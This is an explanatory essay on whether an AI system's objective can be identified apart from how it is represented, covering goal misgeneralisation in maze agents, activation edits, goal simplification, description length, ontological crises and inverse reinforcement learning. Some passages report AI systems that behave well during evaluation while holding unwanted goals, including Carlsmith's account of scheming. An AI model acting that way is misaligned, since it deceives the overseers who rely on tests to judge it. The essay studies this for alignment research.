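# Whether an AI system's true objective can be identified independently of how it is represented

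## What an objective is, and three senses of "independent of its representation"

An objective, or goal, is what a system's choices serve to bring about. Programmers who write a chess engine by hand also write its objective, and can point to the lines of code that score a position. Most current AI systems are instead produced by training, an automatic process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system does well on some measure. Nobody writes an objective into the finished system, so people who want to know its objective have to infer it from what the system does or from what happens inside it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for doing this reliably. Part of the difficulty is practical, and the rest is about whether there is a fact to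 find at all, and whether anyone could find it without first choosing a particular way of encoding or describing goals.

### Networks, policies and rewards

The AI systems discussed here are neural networks. A network takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and outputs other numbers. The weights are the multipliers in that arithmetic. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a fairly small network with about 3.5 million weights. Roughly halfway through that network, a single picture of a maze produces 32,768 activations, which form 128 grids, or "channels", of 16 by 16 numbers each.

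A network that controls an agent computes a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. In a maze, the state is the layout and the positions of the agent and any objects, and the actions are up, down, left and right.

A reward function assigns a number to each state or to each transition (a step from one state to the next). Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a typical one, which gives +1 when the agent reaches the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. A five-step route to the goal then earns 0.6 and a nine-step route 0.2, so the best policy under this function takes the shortest path. A reinforcement learning algorithm has the agent play many times and adjusts its weights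 to make moves that led to higher totals more likely.

The reward function affects the network only by shifting its weights during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training ends, the weights and the current input alone determine what the agent does. What the system optimises for, if anything, may therefore differ from what training optimised it to do. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would have produced the same score in every training maze, so high scores in training fit a door-seeking agent and a red-seeking agent equally well. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door.

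### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a real version of this thought experiment. They trained an agent, a mouse in randomly generated mazes, by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The idea for the maze goes back to Evan Hubinger in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a maze of the same kind.

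The mouse could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than its training reward. The reward function correctly rewarded only reaching the cheese, but in the training mazes the cheese was always in the corner. In a companion experiment with a platform game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end and skip a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication: an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find them wherever they were. The maze agent, however, kept using location as its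 guide until the cheese had been placed across quite a large region.

Features other than position can also stand in for the intended goal. In another version of the maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), following colour over shape. Brown and Young, who trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes, mostly found the reverse. The two studies used different objects, so their results don't contradict each other, but a reader of the reward function could not have told which feature an agent would follow. Brown and Young's agents were still consistent in their choices. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, a single score per object, fitted on part of the data, correctly predicted which of the two objects an agent would reach more often. These were toy mazes of 8 by 8 cells,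 but nothing in the training had required this consistency.

### Two ways to want cheese

Suppose someone watches a mouse of this kind and says that it wants cheese. This could be a summary of the mouse's moves or a claim about a state inside the network.

On the first reading, it states the mouse's behavioural objective, which is the objective that best accounts for what a system does, whatever happens inside it. The term comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who define it more formally as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The word "perfect" matters because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

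Mini and colleagues give an example of such a summary. They studied one of Langosco's networks, which had been trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the top right 5 by 5 block, and collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A statistical model based on three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". So "wants cheese" is a passable summary, but "wants cheese or the corner, depending on the layout" is a better one.

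Behavioural objectives are easy to assign, however. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap arguably has one, namely to behave like a bottle cap, which fits its behaviour perfectly but explains nothing. To summarise behaviour usefully, an observer also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Arghal and colleagues gave a language-model agent the task of reaching a goal square, and in one set of mazes it picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs. An observer can interpret this as a minor second goal or as a lapse in pursuing the only one.

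On the second reading, "wants cheese" describes a represented objective, which the system's internal states encode and the system uses to select its actions. Hubinger and colleagues use the narrower term mesa-objective for the explicit internal criterion by which some networks score the possible outputs or plans they search through. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a broader definition. They say a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, and the goals may be implicit in the weights and activations. Their clearest example is an agent named PlaNet, which has one learned model that predicts the results of candidate action sequences and another that scores those results. The scoring model is the obvious place to start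 looking for PlaNet's objective. The mouse's network has no separate part of that kind, and Ngo and colleagues leave open how far networks like it plan towards goals.

Still, there is some evidence that the mouse has a relevant inner state. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels track the position of the cheese. They then overwrote those channels with values from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese lay elsewhere in the other maze, compared with 11% when it lay in the same place. Raising a single activation often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and head towards the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must carry the information too.

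How much this supports the word "wants" is debatable, because a signal for where the cheese is would be just as useful to a mouse that avoided cheese. Whether the signal is part of an objective depends on how the mouse uses it. The edits are evidence about that use, since the mouse tended to go to the marked spot and not away from it.

The two readings need not agree. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a maze-solver that could behave the same way whether it used good rules of thumb or searched the paths systematically. A commenter on the post objects that two such solvers would match only on the mazes somebody had tried, and that if they matched on every maze, the internal difference would be irrelevant. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, hold that whether a system is an optimiser depends on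 its internal structure, not its outward behaviour.

### Notation, encoding and vocabulary

A representation is an internal state or an external description that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. The mouse's cheese channels are representations, and so is a researcher's sentence about them. Because the word covers both, "independent of its representation" can express three different claims, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

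*Independence from notation* is the claim that the same objective can be written in several ways. "Reach the cheese" can be written as a French sentence, a function that equals 1 when the mouse and the cheese share a cell and 0 otherwise, or a line of code that counts rows from the top of the maze or from the bottom. Given the rules for translating between them, the mouse's goal is the same in each. Arghal and colleagues relied on something like this when they turned a drawn grid into rows of letters for their language model and kept the same square as the goal. Few people would dispute the claim in cases this simple.

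*Independence from encoding* is the claim that an observer can find a system's objective without knowing how the system encodes it. Someone who moves the cheese and infers the mouse's goal from where it goes is relying on this claim. Arghal and colleagues grant that such experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, if the agent behaves optimally and generalises perfectly, and the observer sees everything and can design the environments. They doubt that these conditions hold for agents that run on language models. Someone who rejects the claim will want to look inside the network, perhaps with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the activations.

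*Independence from vocabulary* is the claim that what an objective is about does not depend on anyone's concepts. An agent's or observer's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Human observers describe the maze in terms of cheese, walls and corners, while the network receives pixels. If this claim is true, then whether the mouse is after cheese, the corner or patches of a certain yellow does not depend on anyone having a word for them.

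One can consistently accept that an objective is independent of notation and deny that it is independent of vocabulary. For the agent that preferred the yellow gem, a sceptic can agree that "reach the yellow thing" translates into French or code without loss, but still ask what justifies using the word "yellow". The network's category may include some shades of orange and exclude pale yellows, or it may vary with the object's size. An observer with different colour concepts would draw the line elsewhere and might predict the agent's choices just as well. The sceptic holds that nothing in the agent makes one of these sets of concepts the correct one. Translation works because both languages already share an ontology, so its success is no evidence about which ontology is right.

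The natural reply is that any two descriptions that really differ will predict different moves in some possible maze, built or not, and that moves do not depend on words. This is persuasive for "cheese" and "corner", which predicted different moves as soon as the cheese moved. It is less persuasive when the descriptions agree on every move. The mouse that sometimes took the cheese and sometimes the corner can be described as having two goals that take turns or one goal with a condition attached. Anyone who holds that goals do not depend on vocabulary has to say which description is correct or show that both describe the same goal.

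Independence from encoding is also separate from independence from human concepts. Interpretationists hold that for a system to have a goal is for attributing that goal to explain and predict its behavior well. They can identify the mouse's objective from outside the network and still think the answer is relative to the observer's concepts. Someone else may be sure that there is a fact about the objective that doesn't depend on human concepts, but doubt that any outside test would reveal it.

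Anyone who checks an AI system relies on one or more of these claims. Inferring a system's objective from its behaviour in tests before release assumes that the objective is independent of its encoding. Arghal and colleagues name two weak points in that inference: a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with unwanted goals may behave well for as long as this is useful to it. The second is no longer wholly hypothetical. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press notice for a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Looking inside the network may avoid the problem, but the examiner then has to report the findings in human words. A finding such as "this system aims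 to be honest" is accurate only to the extent that the word "honest" matches the category the network actually uses.

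## Whether a goal stays the same when it is re-described

An agent that learns more about the world often changes the concepts it thinks in. If its goal relied on the old concepts, the agent has to restate it, and the new statement may or may not describe the same goal. Richard Ngo, who was lead author on *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, and a commenter called sunwillrise argued about this online in 2024. Both accepted that a more intelligent AI could probably state its goal more briefly, but they disagreed about whether the goal itself would become simpler.

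### Ngo's argument and the reply

Ngo's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As AI systems become more intelligent, they compress their representations, which means that they store the same information in fewer symbols.
2. A system has to represent its goals somehow, so its goals are among its representations, and the pressure to compress applies to them too.
3. As long as the pressure continues, then, goals drift towards the simplest ones.

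Ngo offered the argument as a warning, because he thought the simplest goals might resemble filling the universe with copies of some tiny physical pattern that means nothing to people.

Ngo later softened the claim about compression, because highly compressed knowledge is slow to use. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory can use it to organise the facts she knows about the park's animals. She doesn't forget those facts, even if she could work some of them out again from the theory. Ngo therefore proposed that intelligence makes representations more systematic, with a few simple ones at the top from which the agent could derive many of the rest.

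Ngo argues that this applies to goals because the line between goals and beliefs is blurred, since wanting something is much like believing that it would be good. An agent with many conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts will also act incoherently, so it has a reason to look for unifying principles. Another commenter doubted that goals become simpler overall as agents get smarter. Dogs seem to have more complex goals than single-celled organisms, and some mathematicians want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Even if each old goal becomes shorter to state, smarter agents may keep adding new ones.

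A deeper objection, from sunwillrise, is that simplicity is a relation between a goal and an ontology, so no goal is simple in itself. When an agent moves from an old ontology O₁ to a new one O₂, a mapping f restates each goal in O₁ as a goal in O₂, and the agent's original goal G becomes f(G). sunwillrise grants that f(G) probably takes fewer bits to write in O₂ than G took in O₁, but proposes a test of whether anything else has changed. The test examines the preimage f⁻¹[f(G)], which is the set of all goals in O₁ that f maps to f(G). If this set contains G and little else, then on this view the encoding has become shorter but the goal is unchanged.

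Ngo replied with the case of someone who believes that the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. Stating this goal faithfully in a modern ontology requires a very long description of a world in which known physics is wrong, the photographs from space are fakes and governments are hiding the truth. Ngo expects the pressure towards simplicity to push the agent to a shorter goal, such as going into space, reaching the poles or extending the frontiers of exploration. Several different old goals could become "go into space", and the preimage of that goal would contain all of them.

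His other example is air, which people once took for a basic substance. It is a mixture of about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. An agent whose goal involves air has to decide whether a slightly different mixture counts, or the same mixture at a much higher pressure. If it decides every such case, its goal becomes long and arbitrary. It may prefer to use the concept "gas" instead, but that turns out to be messy as well.

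Ngo concludes that f, which translates an agent's goals from its old ontology into a new one, cannot both be reversible and produce goals that are simple in the new ontology. sunwillrise replies that f need not be reversible, since a smarter agent may realise that two of its old goals were the same at a deeper level. sunwillrise still expects the old goals that f maps to the same new goal as G to differ only slightly from G, but Ngo does not.

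Even a perfect result on this test would not show that the goal is the same. Suppose a mapping swaps "reach the cheese" and "avoid the cheese" and leaves every other goal alone. Every preimage contains exactly one old goal, but the mapping has reversed what the mouse is after. The preimage shows whether f has merged goals, but not whether it has altered them. sunwillrise avoids the problem by stipulating that the agent reinterprets its goal as faithfully as possible, which leaves open what makes a mapping faithful.

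### Ten numbers, then twenty

sunwillrise illustrates the objection with a simple AI that has to choose a number from 1 to 10, and whose goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. After an upgrade, the AI represents its goal as choosing an even number. This takes fewer bits, but the AI still accepts exactly the same numbers.

Neither side counts the bits. Four bits give 16 codewords, enough for the ten numbers and an "end of list" mark. Listing five numbers and the end mark therefore takes 24 bits. Because the codewords all have the same length, none is the beginning of another, and a reader can tell where each one ends. Bédard (2025) calls this a prefix code in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Now suppose the upgraded AI has 64 ready-made concepts for kinds of number, such as "even", "odd" and "prime". It can pick out any one of them with 6 bits, because 2⁶ is 64.

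The saving depends on how the bits are counted. The old AI could have used a string of ten bits, 0101010101, with a 1 for each acceptable number. An upgraded AI with 1,024 concepts would need 10 bits to pick out "even", so it would save nothing over that string. These figures also exclude the bits needed to store what "even" means, though the AI stores that only once and can reuse it wherever it needs the concept.

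The exchange between Ngo and sunwillrise covers only numbers up to 10. Suppose the AI now has to choose from the numbers 1 to 20.

| Description of the goal | Bits | Is 12 acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of five numbers and an end mark | 24 | No answer |
| Ten-bit string for 1 to 10 | 10 | No answer |
| "Even", chosen from 64 concepts | 6 | Yes |
| "Even", chosen from 1,024 concepts | 10 | Yes |

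The original goal, a list of acceptable numbers, is compatible with all 1,024 ways of dividing the numbers from 11 to 20 into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Re-describing the goal as "even" selects one of them. Someone could add a rule that any number missing from the list is unacceptable, but that rule would be new and would give a different answer from "even".

Translating back doesn't help to choose between "even" and "even up to 10 and odd after that". Both rules give the original five when restricted to the numbers from 1 to 10, although they differ on every number from 11 to 20.

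sunwillrise is right, then, about the range in which the AI formed its goal, where the new description makes no difference. Outside that range, the description can decide what the AI does. An AI that looks numbers up in a stored list and an AI that divides them by 2 may act differently when they first meet 12. Someone might reply that these two had different goals all along. But if a goal includes what the agent would do in cases it has never met, replacing the list with the rule changed the goal and not only its encoding. The mouse that learned to find cheese in the corner was in a similar position, since "cheese" and "corner" agreed in every maze it had seen.

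"Even" is the shorter rule, but that may not make it the better guess about 12. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that simplicity depends on how a rule is written down, while generalisation depends on what the rule does. In Bennett's formal framework, a vocabulary with a word for every possible condition can express every behaviour in a single word, so no behaviour is simpler than any other. He claims that a rule generalises best when it is "weak", meaning it rules out as little as possible while still fitting the task. He reports experiments in which choosing weak rules over short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%. His proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which may not be true of real tasks. He accepts that short rules often generalise well in practice, and attributes this to vocabularies that happen to give weak rules short names.

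### Length in which language?

Computer scientists have a standard way of measuring how briefly someone can describe a thing. Write the thing as a string of bits, x, and choose a programming language, U, that can express any computation. The description length of x relative to U, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program in U that outputs x. *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023) writes this as

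K_U(x) = min { |p| : U ∘ p = x },

where |p| is the length of a program p in bits and U ∘ p is its output. The list and the word "even" correspond to two different programs for the string 0101010101, and K_U counts only the shortest program there is.

The subscript U matters. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that even if simplicity just is having a short description, the choice of language still leaves room for subjectivity. The usual response is the invariance theorem. For any two such languages U and V, there is a constant c for which

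|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This holds because anyone can write an interpreter, a program in U that runs programs written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x, so c need be no larger than the longer of the two interpreters, one for each direction, plus any bits needed to join the programs. Bédard calls the measure universal because any universal computer gives roughly the same result.

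Rough agreement between languages may not be enough to compare particular goals. Suppose one goal takes 6 bits in U and another takes 24. Changing to V can shift each figure by up to c, so the theorem allows the 18-bit difference to become anything from 18 − 2c to 18 + 2c. It guarantees that the shorter goal stays shorter only if the original difference is greater than 2c. If c is 200, the two goals have to differ by more than 400 bits before anyone can say which is simpler without naming a language.

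On the likely size of c, *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Andrey Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, thought estimates from reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A few hundred bits hardly matter for his example, the text of *War and Peace*, but they matter a great deal for a goal that can be stated in one line.

The theorem also doesn't require the languages to be reasonable. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build an awkward case by making one change to an existing language, so that a certain very short program triggers a long program that produces a chosen string. That string is then among the simplest in the new language.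 The same trick would make any goal simple. Most people would reasonably call such a language rigged, but they need some standard other than description length to say why.

None of this makes description length useless for comparing goals. If one goal really takes millions of bits more than another in every language that anyone would use, the constant is a detail. Ngo's argument needs differences of that size, or else a reason to prefer a particular language. (Using simplicity to choose between explanations of an agent's behaviour raises problems of its own.)

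### How much simpler could an AI's goal be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced the same difficulty in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might behave well during training to gain power later. He calls such an AI a schemer. One argument for expecting schemers is that many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, so training could produce a very simple one, while the goal the developers intended may be complicated.

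Carlsmith notes that one version of this argument measures simplicity by the length of a program that does what the network does. That length depends on the programming language, and he says it isn't clear to him when the constant difference between languages can be ignored. He also declines to assume what he calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is an objective property that different measures all track imperfectly. He grants that the measures often agree, though this could have many explanations.

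He prefers to count the parameters, or weights, that a network uses to encode something. Training has a limited number of weights to work with, so this measure at least avoids depending on an arbitrary programming language. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most a million parameters, and a schemer that managed without the concept of honesty would save at most about a millionth of the network's capacity.

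A schemer has to understand what its developers want in order to fake it, so the relevant comparison is how many parameters it takes to aim at different concepts the network already has. Carlsmith imagines a network with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to give each one its own address, so if each bit takes one parameter, aiming at an average concept takes perhaps 50 more parameters than aiming at the easiest one, or one twenty-billionth of the network. He doesn't put much weight on the idea that concepts have addresses, and nobody has measured how many parameters this takes in a real network. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other systems, but that the advantage may be very small.

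The estimate also weakens Ngo's argument. In the number example, "even" took 6 bits to specify because the AI had 64 concepts to choose from, and "prime" would have taken 6 bits too. If an AI needs only slightly more bits to aim at an intricate concept than at a plain one, the pressure to simplify gives it little reason to abandon intricate goals. Carlsmith adds that simple beliefs may succeed because the world contains simple patterns, but that there are no "true goals" for simple goals to match unless some form of moral realism is true. He also finds it hard to believe some of the predictions that follow from strong pressure towards simplicity. For example, if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, an AI trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal.

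This objection doesn't affect Ngo's argument from conflicting goals, which doesn't depend on bit counts. It doesn't affect the flat-earth example either, which raises a different problem. A modern agent can easily think about the edge of the earth, but there is no edge for it to reach.

A goal's simplicity depends on ontology even when it is measured by counting parameters. The number of parameters needed to represent a goal depends on which concepts the network has learned and how it stores them, so the same goal could take few parameters in one network and many in another.

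### Carrying a utility function into a new ontology

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a way to construct a faithful mapping. A utility function assigns each possible state a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces its ontology, the old states may no longer appear in its model of the world, leaving the function with nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects.

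De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. He looks for a mapping φ from the new model's states to the old model's states, in the opposite direction to f. If U is the utility function on the old states, then U ∘ φ is a utility function on the new ones. Its value at a new state is the average utility of the corresponding old states, weighted by probability.

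Many mappings are possible, so de Blanc sets some requirements. The mapping should depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled, and if the models have nearly identical structures, it should be nearly one to one. He therefore also looks for a mapping in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as using the new model directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should predict similar observations. A computer then searches for the pair of mappings with the smallest total mismatch, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

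De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one. The new second square corresponded to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, while the middle square was divided almost equally between the old second and third. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as one would hope.

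The same mapping gives less natural results for goals that de Blanc didn't try. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of its four squares. In the longer corridor, the fourth square would have a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so an agent that used to care about a single square would now get about half credit for standing on the one next to it. Translating into the other model and back is also less exact in the middle of the corridor. An agent that starts on the middle square returns to it with a probability of only 0.276, and lands on each of the neighbouring squares with a probability of about 0.36. De Blanc describes this round trip as close to changing nothing, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle.

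De Blanc keeps the agent's observations and actions fixed while everything else changes, so these observations and actions link the two models. The right-hand end probably does better because the agent can see it, while the squares in the middle all look the same.

The procedure makes the goal independent of notation by removing labels from the problem, but the goal still depends on an ontology. The procedure begins with a utility function that programmers defined on states they chose, and a different measure of mismatch might lead to a different goal. The search also stopped at several different answers. De Blanc judges the result by intuition, and accepts that there is also some case for standing one step from the right-hand end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. He calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

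De Blanc also considers defining a goal only by the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its ontology changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. Of the proposals here, this comes closest to a goal that doesn't depend on an ontology. De Blanc rejects it because the people who build agents care about the world, not the signal, which an agent might learn to manipulate.

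*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers cannot make a training objective depend directly on anything they cannot observe. If a drone sends them camera images and laser measurements, they can base its reward on those, but not directly on the actual shapes of the objects around it.

### What the concepts in a goal refer to

John Wentworth gave a more general account of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care mostly about things they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Statisticians call such quantities latent variables. People also care about the true state of these things, not just their own estimate of it. Someone who wants a distant stranger to be happy doesn't merely want to believe that the stranger is happy. But the variable "happiness" belongs to that person's model of the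 world, and another model may contain nothing that matches it.

The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth describes the difficulty this creates for an AI that wants to help a person. If the AI uses the person's model, it takes on that model's errors, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about, as in his extreme example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

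Behaviour alone won't settle whether a goal stays the same when it is re-described. People act on their estimates, so their actions don't show how they value the things they are wrong about, or the lives of people they cannot affect. However, Wentworth doesn't think all latent variables exist only in one mind's model. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree helps to predict the next.

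Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned this observation into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that connects X₁ and X₂, so that once its value is known, neither set gives further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if someone could also work out her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

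The "only if" part has a short proof. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. If Bob's variable always determines Alice's, then X₁ must determine Alice's variable, and by the same reasoning so must X₂.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any large enough portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about a distant one. De Blanc's agent cared about temperature, so within the theorem's conditions its goal would survive the change of physics, at least approximately. If Alice's temperature is some function h of Bob's variable, her utility function u(temperature) becomes u(h(Bob's variable)), and neither has to choose a measure of mismatch.

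This result is the best support so far for the idea that what a goal is about can be independent of vocabulary, but it covers only a limited class of goals. Variables of this kind don't always exist, even approximately. Alice and Bob must also agree on what they will observe and how to divide it into parts. Someone who expects to fall off the edge of the earth doesn't make the same predictions as a modern geographer, so the theorem doesn't apply to Ngo's example.

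Abram Demski discusses such cases in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). Suppose that people think of depression as one condition, while an AI models it as a cluster of linked phenomena with no single underlying variable. It would be a mistake for the AI to try to convince people that depression has gone, or to fall back on their cruder model. Demski thinks that looking for the most faithful translation is close to the right approach, but that there may not be a good one. He suggests that the AI should use models that people would accept, by their own standards, as tracking what they care about. For example, a patient can trust an expert's judgement of how depressed she is over her own. But because hidden variables may not objectively exist, Demski leaves it to people to say what would count as a more accurate model of them, so the translated goal depends openly on human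 standards.

Demski also develops the example of someone who has built her whole morality around keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy, and who then learns that there are no ghosts. She might keep her values and drop the explanation, so that she still thinks lying is wrong. She might give up everything she had justified by ghosts, and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might try to work out which of her values she would have come to hold anyway. While she believed in ghosts, she could have acted the same way under all three, just as nothing about the numbers from 1 to 10 settles what to do with 12. Demski thinks that she would need philosophical help to decide, and that she might not trust her first reaction.

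## What behaviour reveals when the agent is assumed to be rational

Watching Demski's ghost believer could not have revealed which values she held, but watching a simpler agent might reveal its goal. Suppose an observer knows the rules of the agent's environment, sees what the agent does in every situation, and knows that it pursues its goal competently. (Agents whose rationality or beliefs are unknown raise a separate problem.) If the observer can then work out the goal without looking inside the agent, goals can be identified independently of how they are encoded, at least for rational agents. If the goal is still ambiguous, the cause can't be poor data or an incompetent agent.

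### What choices between gambles fix

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument that choices can reveal more than an order of preference. They showed that if an agent's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Its choices determine that function except for its scale and zero point.

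Suppose a mouse likes cheese best, then the corner, then an empty square. It is indifferent between getting the corner for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of cheese and a 40% chance of an empty square. If cheese has a utility of 1 and the empty square 0, the corner must have a utility of 0.6. If cheese instead has a utility of 13 and the empty square 3, the corner must have a utility of 9, because 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 3 = 9. The mouse makes the same choices either way. In general, two utility functions U₁ and U₂ produce the same preferences between all gambles if and only if U₂ = aU₁ + b for some positive a.

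The numbers 1 and 13 are therefore notation, but the mouse does value the corner 60% of the way from the empty square to the cheese. The observer needs to see choices involving gambles to discover this, because choices between guaranteed outcomes would show only the order in which the mouse ranks them.

### A reward that fits every policy

Agents in mazes act step by step and seldom face such simple gambles. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning for this setting in 2000. One difficulty they noticed is that a constant reward function fits whatever the agent does, because all policies are equally good if every state has the same reward.

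*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains why more observation doesn't identify the reward function. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it takes leads to at least as much future reward as any other action would. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Further observations can add inequalities that rule out more reward functions, but a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them because it makes both sides equal.

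Amin and Singh respond by requiring a method to find the right reward function only when the agent cares about something. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent, so it may do anything, including exactly what a cheese-seeking agent would do. Any method guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent would therefore sometimes be wrong about the cheese-seeking one. This is a sensible way to define the problem, but it means the observer assumes the agent has a goal rather than learning this from its behaviour.

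### Moving reward along a corridor

Other reward functions fit the same behaviour less trivially. The calculation below uses a discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its value if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The return of a route is the sum of its discounted rewards.

Potential shaping is a way to change a reward function without changing which policies are best. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s. Then replace the reward R(s, s′) for moving from s to s′ with

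R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the +γΦ(s₁) from the first. The same cancellation happens at every later step. If the route is endless, the last remaining term shrinks to zero, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀) in total. Every route from s₀ changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

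Now take a corridor with three squares, A, B and C, in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for entering C and nothing otherwise. Until it reaches C, it can move one square in either direction or stay where it is. Once in C, it stays there. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0.

| Move | R | R′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 1 | −4 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.5 |
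| Stay in A or C | 0 | 0 |

Under R, the return for walking from A to C is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under R′ it is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4), which is also 0.9. The agent gains nothing under R′ by repeatedly collecting the 4.5, because going from A to B and back gives 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. From B, going on to C gives a return of −4, while staying in B for ever or returning to A for good gives −5. The agent therefore walks straight to C under both reward functions.

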